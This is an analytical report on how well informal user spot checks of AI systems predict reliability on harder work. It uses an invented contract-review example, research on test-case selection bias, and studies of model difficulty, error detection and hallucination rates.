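# Do Easy Spot Checks Predict How Reliably an AI Will Do Harder Work?

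## What a spot check is and what it is asked to show

A spot check is an informal trial in which a user gives an AI system a few cases, reads the answers and decides whether they are good enough. These systems are mostly large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language) and agents (language models with tools that let them search files, run code or change records). Nobody writes a specification of how well such a system will do a particular person's job. Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but those questions won't include a purchasing clerk's own work. So people try a few cases themselves. Often they then hand over work that is longer or harder than anything they tried, or where mistakes would do more harm, and it is far from obvious how much they learned about that work from the trial.

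### What people do when they try a model

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about spot checks, popularly called vibe-testing, and 42 of them (82%) said they had tested a model this way. Of those who described their methods, nearly three quarters typically try tasks from their own work, and 65% compare the outputs of different models. About half check tone or personality, 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handles them, and 39% run the same prompt again to see whether the answer changes. While 51% improvise their tests, only 10% keep a consistent set.

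When they judge the answers, 92% care about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about fit with their own way of working. Only 20% care about stability, which is a little worrying because someone who runs each prompt once can't tell whether the system would get it right every time.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. They kept only reports that named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a qualitative verdict. Language models extracted the tests, and the researchers checked them by hand. Testers varied the type of task, its complexity, how much real-world context they gave, how tightly they constrained the answer, and whether they supplied a document to work from. They judged whether the answer was correct and clear, how tiring it was to read, how much the model resisted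 instructions, and whether it felt human.

The 82% figure can't be applied to the general public, because all but three respondents called themselves technical or AI experts, 92% use AI daily, and everyone had chosen to answer a survey with "vibe-testing" in its title. The definition they read was also broad enough to include people who test without meaning to. The researchers picked the 40 reports for variety and don't claim they are representative, and people who publish a comparison presumably test more elaborately than people who don't. The questionnaire didn't cover how many cases people try, how hard those cases are, or what work they hand over afterwards. The study is therefore decent evidence of what a spot check looks like among heavy users, but it provides almost no evidence of how well a spot check predicts anything.

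Firms that build products on these models do something similar. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of such firms' builders, twelve participants described starting with "vibe checks", or unstructured testing before any formal metrics. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies, all connected with one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and three had structured test sets with automated scoring. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of teams already running agents in production rely on human evaluation, though this can be much more careful than a spot check. They do so partly because some mistakes take longer to appear. A programmer can compile and test code within minutes, but mistakes by an agent that handles insurance cases show up later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

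### Three questions a trial may have to answer

People run spot checks to answer different questions: which of two models suits them better, whether a system works at all, and how often it will fail on their real work.

Most published trials are about choosing between models. Every report in the corpus of Itzhak and colleagues compares models, and *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, a piece in the newsletter One Useful Thing by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, advises people to interview their AI because they care about which model is best for their own needs. A spot check suits that purpose, since the person judging the models is the one affected by the choice.

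The answer does depend heavily on who is asking, and how. Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short programming problems, used language models to rewrite them in the manner of different users, and had language models judge which of two responses each user would prefer. For an imagined beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original wording and in 77% on the beginner's wording. Neutral paraphrases only moved it to 6%. (Human judges agreed well with the automated ones on a sample of original prompts from other pairings of models, but not on the handful of rewritten prompts, so the true size of the swing is uncertain.)

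Under that experiment's scoring rule, a preference for one model is also weak evidence of how often it fails. A model won if it alone solved the problem. If both models solved it, or neither did, qualities such as clarity and style decided the winner. A model with a 77% win rate could therefore solve nearly every problem or fail often.

Models can also keep the same ranking on new material even when their scores change. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what test scores justify, discusses ImageNet, a long-running test of image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Someone who tries two models on easy material may well pick the better one without knowing how often it will fail on difficult material.

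Whether a system works at all takes even less to establish. If nobody knows whether a model can open a scanned contract and produce a list of duties, one good list settles it. (One bad list doesn't settle the opposite, because a clearer prompt might have worked.)

In this report, predicting reliability means estimating how often the system will fail on a particular body of real work. A person needs at least a rough estimate before they stop checking the output. A trial can answer the other two questions without providing that estimate.

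### Ten short contracts

Suppose a small firm wants an AI system to read its supplier contracts and list the obligations in them: payment dates, minimum orders, notice periods, and insurance. A manager tests the system on ten short contracts, checks each list against the contract, and finds all ten correct. The contracts it will handle in practice are more varied. In the table, a failure is a list that leaves out an obligation or gets one wrong. The numbers are invented, and the firm does not know the failure rates.

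| Contracts | Share of the real work | True failure rate | Expected failures per 100 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Long | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| All | 100% | 11.5% | 11.5 |

Each of the manager's ten contracts is a probe, meaning one case that a user tries in a spot check. The firm's whole pile is the target task, meaning the real work the user wants to hand over, with its own mix of easy and hard cases. The definition includes the mix because the same system's failure rate changes with it. The failure rate is 11.5% for this firm but would be 1% for a firm with only short contracts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise states that decisions about which agent to deploy vary with the sample of tasks and its mix of difficulties.

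Reliability is how often the system does the target task acceptably, and how steadily it does so when someone repeats the task. Two systems can both succeed in 80% of attempts but differ in steadiness. A steady one might handle the same eight contracts in ten correctly on every run and get the other two wrong every time, while an erratic one gets each contract right on four runs out of five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a score called outcome consistency. For each task, it takes the success rate p over repeated runs and computes (2p − 1)², then averages the results over the tasks. The steady system scores 1, because its p is always 1 or 0, and the erratic system scores 0.36. Once the firm has found the two contracts that the steady system gets wrong, it can send them to a person. It can't do this with the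 erratic system, because the errors can fall on different contracts in each run.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, five times on each task in two test suites, one of general assistant work and one of customer service. They found low outcome consistency across all the models. They treat reliability as having four parts, which they measure separately from average accuracy: consistency, robustness (holding up when wording or tools change), predictability (confidence that matches success) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). How much reliability is enough depends on whether someone checks the work. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. A firm whose lawyer rereads every contract can tolerate failures that would ruin a firm that files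 the lists unread.

### Difficult for whom?

The contract example uses length as a stand-in for difficulty, but difficulty can mean difficulty for people or for a model. Human difficulty is how likely people are to fail a case, or how likely they expect to be to fail it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) score it from 0 to 100, as the percentage of failures that people anticipate for an average person. Unscrambling "efe" into a word scores 18, adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50. Model difficulty is how likely a given AI model is to fail a case, and it may rank cases in a different order.

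Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty for models without asking people at all. They gathered the right and wrong answers of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty β:

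P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. The researchers then compared β with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest rank correlations (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) were 0.56 for answer length in one set of mathematics problems and 0.49 for reasoning steps in another. In the first set, the correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08.

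School grade and question length are crude measures of difficulty, which may explain some of the mismatch. But *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the records of 10,000 human solvers per puzzle in the New York Times word game Spelling Bee, and still found a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' misses. Similarly, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that mark short written answers, found that the items human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones the models did badly on. By analogy, a system may not miss the same clauses that two lawyers would argue over.

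Zhou and colleagues found a closer link: in nearly all their tests, correctness fell markedly as human difficulty rose. Their questions ranged from trivial to nearly impossible (additions of up to 100 digits, for example), and they had chosen and scaled their difficulty measures to match what people expect. Both results are probably right. Across a very wide range of difficulty, tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for models, but among tasks of roughly similar difficulty, a person's sense of which is harder is a poor guide to which one the model will get wrong. The 40% failure rate on long contracts is a fact about one system, and nobody can infer it from how tiring a paralegal finds long contracts.

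### From ten contracts to an expectation

The manager reasons from ten correct lists to a belief about the whole pile in five steps, any of which can go wrong.

1. The manager chooses the cases, and they may be easier than the pile, as they are here.
2. The manager judges the answers, and may pass a plausible list with an obligation missing (Zhou and colleagues found that people often overlook errors on difficult questions).
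3. The manager counts the successes, and ten out of ten is still compatible with a failure rate well above zero.
4. The manager extends the result to harder work, where the failure rate may be many times higher.
5. The manager forms an expectation, perhaps by treating the system like a new employee who has just done ten contracts well.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that are together sufficient for a test score to generalize to new cases of the same kind. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out, for instance, cases its developers trained it on. They must also be independent random draws from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. The firm's private contracts are probably independent of the model, but they aren't random draws from the pile, since the manager took only short ones. Even a random sample of short contracts would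 support a conclusion only about short contracts. Applying the result to other material, or using it to make a decision, requires further assumptions that need their own evidence.

They borrow a comparison from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who likened such steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others hold, so extra care at one step doesn't make up for a lapse at another. A manager who rechecks the ten short lists word by word will be surer of those ten but will learn nothing about the long contracts, which account for 8 of the 11.5 failures expected in every hundred.

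## How users choose the cases they try

The manager who tried ten short contracts picked them because somebody had to check the answers, and short contracts are quicker to check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that checking a list of obligations takes five minutes for a short contract, 20 minutes for a medium one and an hour for a long one. Ten short contracts take 50 minutes to check. Ten contracts in the proportions of the real work take almost three and a half hours, including two hours for the two long ones.

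A selection effect is the error that arises when the cases someone tries differ systematically from the cases that matter. It doesn't require carelessness or bias. A busy person who wants a quick answer tends to try short cases that are easy to check.

### Cases that are quick to check

There is little direct evidence of how AI users choose between easy and hard cases. *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), a user study, found that people commonly began with "fun" queries and only later used the system for structured work in their own field. Their first impressions presumably came from questions that had little to do with that work.

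Some better evidence comes incidentally from research on spot checks. Itzhak and colleagues needed human judges to compare pairs of answers to programming problems. Because the comparisons were demanding, they gave each of six graduate students only 12 of the easier ones, about an hour's work, and filtered the sample for length and for some agreement among the automated judges. That was reasonable, and they reported it openly. But if researchers who think hard about method leave out long cases because they take too long to judge, a manager with a free hour will probably do the same.

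Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, describe a similar habit among developers, who often prefer the data they already have to data that would suit the purpose. This is called the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Their paper draws on general psychology and doesn't measure how strong the habit is.

### Cases that seem likely to succeed

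People also tend to test cases where they expect a "yes". *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes the classic demonstration, the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. The experimenter gives participants the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asks them to find the rule behind the sequence. Participants propose other sequences, such as 3-5-7, and learn whether each one fits. The rule is that the numbers ascend, but people find it hard to discover. The usual explanation is the positive test strategy, in which people try examples that fit their guess instead of looking for ones that could disprove it.

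Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might try 3-5-7 and then 10-12-14. Both get a yes, and the person grows more confident in a wrong answer. Trying 1-2-9 would have exposed the mistake, because it doesn't go up by two but still gets a yes.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, the psychologists who named the strategy in 1987, argued that it often works well and that its value depends on how the guess overlaps with the real rule. If the real rule were "even numbers that go up by two", 3-5-7 would get a no, which would disprove the guess. In Wason's task, every sequence that fits the guess also fits the real rule, so testing those sequences can never disprove the guess.

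Short contracts put the manager in nearly the same position. A system that reads every contract perfectly will pass all ten short ones, and the system in the example, which fails 40% of long contracts, will pass all ten about 90% of the time. The manager needs longer contracts to tell the two systems apart. Even a sceptic who starts with short contracts to be fair gets the same uninformative passes.

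Most of the evidence that people use the positive test strategy in practical work comes from software testing. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) ran two experiments in which people of varying expertise tested programs. They found substantial evidence of the strategy, though more expert testers relied on it less. A companion study, *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), suggested that both expertise and complete specifications reduce the bias. People who run spot checks usually have no training in testing and no written specification of the job, so if these findings carry over, the bias should be strongest among them.

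Later work supports this. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a literature survey, reports that testers design and run more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than tests that could reveal failures, and that this bias leads to more defects in the finished product. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023), a family of experiments, found that time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias among testers. People who build their own spreadsheets may resemble AI users more closely, since most aren't software professionals. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) argues that they test their work under favourable conditions, and cites a theory that they rely on a "sniff" test. However, the paper bases this argument on psychology and gives no count of what spreadsheet builders actually did.

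One survey looks like evidence against all this, although it asked about a hypothetical choice. Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2024), in *Unveiling Assumptions*, asked 127 software engineers who worked in quality assurance at two European companies to imagine that they had time for two of three tests on a game. Two of the tests started a new game, one with a hero the player designs and one with a random hero, and the third loaded a saved game. 96% chose dissimilar tests by including the saved game, which a random pick would do two times in three. Some preferred the random hero because randomness seemed likely to expose bugs. However, all three tests were short, so choosing varied ones would have taken no extra time. Testers can also pick two very different tests and expect both to pass.

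Some people who test AI systems look for failures, for instance by giving deliberately vague instructions. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, builders of AI products described "hammering" a system to see its errors, and one deliberately showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would plan for its mistakes. This is a good way to find out how a system fails, but it overstates how often the system fails on ordinary work, because testers choose cases likely to cause errors rather than easy ones.

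### How far the choice shifts the pass rate

A short formula covers both directions. For each case in the target task, let s be the chance that the system handles it correctly, and let c be the chance that the user picks it for a given probe. Then:

expected pass rate in the trial = mean(s) + Cov(c, s) / mean(c)

The first term is the true pass rate, and the second is the selection effect. The covariance, Cov(c, s), is positive when the user is more likely to pick cases the system gets right, and negative when the user is more likely to pick cases it gets wrong.

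The expected pass rate weights each case by its chance of being in the trial, so it equals mean(c × s) / mean(c). The covariance of c and s is, by definition, mean(c × s) − mean(c) × mean(s). Solving this for mean(c × s) and substituting the result into the expected pass rate gives the formula.

In the firm's usual mix, 100 contracts include 50 short, 30 medium and 20 long ones. The AI succeeds on 99% of the short contracts, 90% of the medium and 60% of the long, so its true pass rate is 88.5%. This time the manager draws 90% of the probes from the short contracts and 10% from the medium ones.

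- For any one probe, each short contract has a 0.9 / 50 = 0.018 chance of selection, each medium contract has a 0.1 / 30 = 0.0033 chance, and each long contract has none. The mean over the pile is 0.01.
- The mean of c × s is (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90) / 100 = 0.00981.
- The covariance is 0.00981 − 0.01 × 0.885 = 0.00096.
- Dividing by 0.01 gives a selection effect of 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points.

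The trial's expected pass rate is therefore 88.5% + 9.6% = 98.1%. Its expected failure rate is 1.9%, compared with 11.5% for the real work. The next table compares this trial with three others, assuming that the manager draws each contract independently in the stated proportions.

| Contracts in the trial | Expected failure rate | Chance that all ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| Short only | 1% | 90% |
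| 90% short, 10% medium | 1.9% | 83% |
| Same mix as the real work | 11.5% | 29% |
| Long only | 40% | 0.6% |

If most of the ten contracts the manager tries are short, there is an 83% chance that all ten lists will be perfect, even though the system fails on more than one contract in nine. A representative sample of ten would include at least one failure 71% of the time. Trying more contracts from the same mix doesn't help, since even a thousand would only give a more precise estimate of the 1.9% failure rate on that mix, rather than the system's overall failure rate.

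A lopsided sample is harmless if the way it was chosen is unrelated to how well the system does. The manager could test only contracts from suppliers whose names begin with A, provided the system does no better or worse on those. But the manager can't see which features affect the system's performance. The ten contracts tested might all be clean digital files because those were easiest to open, while half the pile is crooked scans.

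People's sense of difficulty only roughly predicts a model's errors, so choosing contracts that look slightly easier may bias a spot check less than the formula suggests. Leaving out the longest fifth of the contracts would bias it more seriously, at least with the failure rates assumed here.

### Puzzles the model may already know

The formula assumes that every probe comes from the target task, but some don't. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 39% of respondents use a small set of personal test prompts, and 18% have a "golden prompt" that they always use to judge a new model quickly. The researchers withheld these prompts for privacy, so readers can't tell how many are well-known riddles or logic puzzles.

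A well-known puzzle is a poor test because its answer may appear in many places in the model's training text. If it does, the model can give the right answer without being able to solve a new puzzle of the same kind. A user can check for this by changing the puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. A prompt that someone invented can also lose its value if it is posted with the right answer in a public review, because a developer may collect both as training text. It is unclear how much this inflates the results of casual trials.

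A model's performance on a puzzle, even a brand-new one, is only weak evidence of how well it will handle contracts. A fixed set of prompts is still useful because it lets a user compare this month's model with last month's on equal terms, though it doesn't show how often either will miss a payment date in a contract.

### Rewording until it works

People often change the request when the first answer is bad, so a case may get more than one attempt. One participant in *From Prompting to Partnering* reported sometimes having to refine a prompt several times to get the desired answer. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* that people without AI expertise explored opportunistically instead of systematically when designing prompts for a chatbot.

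Rewording a failed prompt is sensible. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a model would often fail a task and then succeed after a slight change of wording, so one failure was not reliable evidence that it lacked the skill. Rewording becomes a problem when the user forgets the failed attempts and records the case as a pass.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

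1 − (1 − p)^k

A long contract has a 60% chance of success on one attempt and a 93.6% chance of at least one success in three. If the manager tries a representative set of contracts, allows up to three attempts at each, and notices every failure, the recorded failure rate falls from 11.5% to about 1.3%. That is lower than in the trial of mostly short contracts.

This calculation applies to an erratic system. If a system gives the same result even when the wording changes, retrying makes no difference. Real systems are presumably somewhere in between.

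The failure rate that matters to the firm depends on whether someone will check the lists. If a clerk will check every list and ask again when something is missing, 1.3% is a fair estimate of the failures that remain, although the firm should also count the clerk's time. If the firm will file the lists unread, the relevant rate is 11.5%, because nobody will ask again.

A better prompt can also be a real improvement. Suppose the system misses an insurance duty in an appendix. Adding "include obligations found in appendices" may help with many contracts, while adding "don't forget the insurance in Appendix B" gives away the answer to one of them. Users can check whether a change helps more generally by trying the final wording on contracts that played no part in writing it.

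### When the trial stops

Many vibe-testers improvise their trials, with no fixed number of cases in mind. *ChainForge* (2023), which describes a visual tool for comparing prompts and models, found that even a few lab users with relevant expertise had trouble imagining how to make their tests systematic. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues identified a tendency to overgeneralize as one barrier to designing good prompts. Neither study measured how many cases people try before they give up or declare success, so the size of the following effects in ordinary use is unknown.

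Suppose many managers try the same system, which has a true pass rate of 88.5%, on random contracts from the firm's pile. Each manager accepts it after three passes in a row and rejects it at the first failure. About 69% will accept it, 11.5% will reject it after a single contract, and the rest will reject it after one or two passes followed by a failure. None of them will see a pass rate close to 88.5%, because three contracts or fewer can only produce rates of 0%, 50%, 67% or 100%. Two managers could easily disagree about whether the system works just because they happened to open different contracts first.

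Testing until the results look good is worse. A manager might dismiss early failures as startup problems and stop once three contracts in a row have passed. Any system that sometimes succeeds will eventually meet that standard. On long contracts, where the system fails 40% of the time, this takes about nine attempts on average. A manager who remembers only the last three will see a perfect record.

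The two habits can also combine with the choice of cases. A person who starts with the easiest contract, works upwards and stops after three passes will never reach the hard ones. Someone who starts with the hardest contract and stops at the first failure may reject a system that would have handled most of the contracts.

### Testing with recent work of one's own

A good reply to much of this is that the manager can test on the firm's own contracts, which no benchmark contains. Most respondents to the vibe-testing survey do try tasks from their own work. Itzhak and colleagues also found that 86% of those who answered had encountered a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, and 61% thought that benchmarks don't measure how well a model fits their workflow. One product builder in *Results-Actionability Gap* called standard benchmarks "bordering on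 useless" for the product's context, and the paper defends informal checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems.

These figures show that users find benchmarks inadequate, but not that the users' own impressions were more accurate. The survey also didn't cover how people choose which of their tasks to try. A contract from the firm's own files is more relevant than an examination question, but a user who tries ten of those contracts may still pick only short ones.

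The reply holds best when the user takes recent cases as they came, such as the last ten contracts to arrive, instead of picking ten that come to mind. Memory is also selective. Vakali and Tantalaki describe the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Taking the cases in order reduces the influence of both memory and convenience on which ones the user tries.

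Finished work has another advantage. If a lawyer has already listed the obligations in last month's contracts, the manager can compare the system's lists with the lawyer's. Checking a long contract no longer takes an hour, so the original reason for avoiding it mostly disappears. (The lawyer's list may contain mistakes, of course, but it gives the manager something to compare.)

Recent work also has to resemble the work to come. If long contracts arrive mainly at the end of the year, the last ten in June may include none. Even ten contracts picked at random from the whole pile would include no long ones about 11% of the time. Testing on recent work fails altogether when the user plans to hand over something new. A firm that has only read supplier contracts and wants the system to start on leases has no recent leases to try, and its good results on supplier contracts come from a different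 kind of document.

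## Whether easy-looking cases are safe and whether users notice errors

A trial on short contracts doesn't cover long ones, but a manager could still rely on the system for contracts that look easy if it almost never failed on them and the manager noticed when it did. Zhou and colleagues tested both conditions on models released between 2020 and 2023. Those models are long out of date, so their scores don't describe current systems, but the way they failed on easy cases still matters to anyone running a trial.

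### Thirty-two models and no safe level

The researchers compared ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models, which had only learned to continue a text. The others had been trained further to follow instructions, as chatbots are, often using people's ratings of their answers. All of the models answered five kinds of question.

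| Kind of question | What the model had to do | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the biggest city within some distance of another | 2,341 | How obscure the starting city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
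| Transformations | Reformat or rework a piece of text or data | 730 | Length, and how far the output differs from the input |

To choose these measures, the researchers asked people in a first study how hard they expected questions to be. For most kinds of question, they kept the candidate measure that best tracked those expectations. They then converted all the measures to the common 0-to-100 scale of human difficulty.

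They put every question to the models in 15 wordings, taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. They used simple rules to sort the roughly 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response fails to answer the question because the model refuses, hedges, or produces text that can't be read as an answer.

The correlation between human difficulty and correctness was strong everywhere except for BLOOM on addition, so people's expectations were a fair guide to the overall trend. They weren't a guide to where the models were safe. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. (There was one exception, science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect at the low end of the scale.)

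Addition shows why this is a problem for users. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183 so regularly that nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could often add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people reason to rely on them, but a model could still fail on "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might get the sum right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead.

A model can be unreliable on easy cases even when its success correlates strongly with difficulty, because the correlation only reflects whether success falls as difficulty rises. Difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model's errors fall on the cases that people find hard, is a stricter test. A model with perfect concordance gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. When success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, Zhou and colleagues' measure of concordance is the curve's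 steepest slope, g, rescaled to 100 × g / (g + 1). Here are two invented models.

| Human difficulty | Success, steep model | Success, gentle model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 30 | 99% | 60% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 1% | 40% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 30% |

Both models succeed half the time overall, and in both the rank correlation between difficulty and success is a perfect −1. But a user can hand the easy cases to the steep model and keep the hard ones, while the gentle model fails on three in ten of even the easiest cases. In the study, the models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than the raw models, but their success was less concordant with difficulty.

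Zhou and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that developers' aims explain this. Developers can raise a benchmark score through hard questions as well as easy ones, and training material may have come to include more difficult examples.

They also found that the newer models were less sensitive to wording than the raw ones, but that some wordings produced fewer errors on hard questions and more on easy ones. A manager who rewords a prompt until it works on one difficult contract could therefore make the system slightly worse at simple ones, and wouldn't find out without retesting those.

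### Wrong answers that people accepted

In the second human study, participants marked a model's answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to mark a wrong answer as correct. Easy questions might still be safe in practice if models seldom failed on them and people caught the failures, so the researchers looked for a range of difficulty where models made few errors and people seldom missed them.

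The study found a safe level of difficulty only for easy additions and for a fairly wide range of anagrams, both of which people can check without much trouble. Being easy to check seems to matter more than being easy to answer. Few people could unscramble a long word in their heads, but anyone can compare the letters once somebody proposes a solution. People could tell when a question was hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to hard questions, and they didn't reject more answers as the models' errors became more common.

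In a list of contract obligations, wrong entries are easier to catch than missing ones. A manager can confirm a listed payment date by looking at one clause. But to find an obligation that the system left out, managers have to read the whole contract, which is the work the system was supposed to save them.

An example with invented figures can show how overlooked errors affect a trial. Suppose the trial uses the firm's usual mix of contracts, and the manager notices 90% of the faulty lists for short contracts, 60% for medium ones and 30% for long ones.

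| Contracts | Failures per 100 contracts | Share noticed | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 3 | 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Long | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| All | 11.5 | 40% | 4.65 | 6.85 |

The manager would record a failure rate of under 5% instead of 11.5%. Ten contracts in the right proportions would all seem fine to the manager 62% of the time, compared with 29% for someone who catches every failure. Long contracts would appear to fail only 12% of the time instead of 40%, so the manager would underestimate how much worse the system does on longer contracts. This is another reason to test on contracts a lawyer has already reviewed.

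It is unclear how far the human results carry over to a workplace. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, paid them £9 an hour, and acknowledge that most weren't experts. An experienced contracts manager should be better at noticing errors in a contract than a non-expert is at noticing them in graduate chemistry, and has more to lose by missing them. But people often use an AI system because they can't easily do the work themselves, and in those cases they are non-experts too.

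### What the critics said, and what newer models do

Four outside experts commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). They mostly praised it, though one said it only confirmed an existing suspicion. Their main complaint was that the study was already dated. The journal received the paper in June 2023 and published it in September 2024, by which time OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers). Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher in computational linguistics, tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and found that it did significantly better on problems where GPT-4 had failed.

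Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and data, objected to the tasks, saying that anagrams, sums and city distances are particularly difficult for language models and that he doubted many people use the models for them. His point about difficulty has some merit, because language models take in text in chunks that often contain several letters, so a five-letter puzzle can be harder for them than it looks. But this also illustrates the problem, since a user who doesn't know it will expect the model to get a five-letter puzzle right.

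The paper acknowledges other limits. It leaves out models that use reasoning techniques or tools such as a calculator, and it lacks information on how often real users phrase requests in each of the 15 ways. Its difficulty scores also run high for some kinds of question because most participants weren't experts. The paper's three sample geography questions all score above 91 out of 100, so a failure on one of the lowest-scored geography questions isn't necessarily a failure on something that looks easy. The addition and anagram results are better evidence about easy-looking questions because their difficulty scores extend much lower.

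In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the criticism that the models they had tested were old by giving examples from four 2024 models, including o1-preview. That model unscrambled "electroluminescence" but, given "myyum", answered "mummy" instead of "yummy", though "mummy" has one more m than the puzzle. Another model solved a very complicated geography question and missed a much simpler one. The researchers picked these pairs to show that such failures still happened, and they call them anecdotal. The examples are compatible with Haya's quick test, because the newer models could fail far less often on easy cases and still not be safe on them.

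The evidence on easy cases is patchy for the models of late 2026, but some of it is encouraging. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its test of factual knowledge and removed "saturated" questions, which usually means questions that nearly all good models now answer correctly. So current models hardly fail in some areas, though nobody chose those questions because they looked easy to people.

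Other evidence suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is a commentator's summary of impressions rather than a measurement, but it concerns a current model and a task most human assistants find easy. Rabanser and colleagues also found low consistency in models up to mid-2026, so one pass on an easy case is unlikely to guarantee the next.

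Updates can also make a model worse at particular kinds of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. The contract system fails in the same way. A manager who had tried the older version and trusted the higher overall score would have had no warning of the decline.

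This evidence doesn't justify assuming that a 2026 model gets simple sums wrong the way GPT-4 did. But whether easy-looking cases are safe remains unsettled, because none of the evidence gives a failure rate for them.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Raw models in the 2024 study often gave no usable answer. Newer models did this less, and GPT-4 almost always answered, but plausible wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant responses. Avoidance also didn't rise much with difficulty, as it would if a model declined the questions it was likely to get wrong. For someone running a spot check, a refusal is much better than a wrong answer because nobody has to check it.

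How much current models guess is better documented than how they do on easy cases. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, among them law, health and business. The revised version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies open answers and a single run per question. The firm calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

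hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, not among all questions. A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of what the model writes is false. (Apart from the partial answers, this is the same ratio that Zhou and colleagues used to show that guessing had grown.)

In the autumn of 2026, the rate for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both at 50%. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis measured 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

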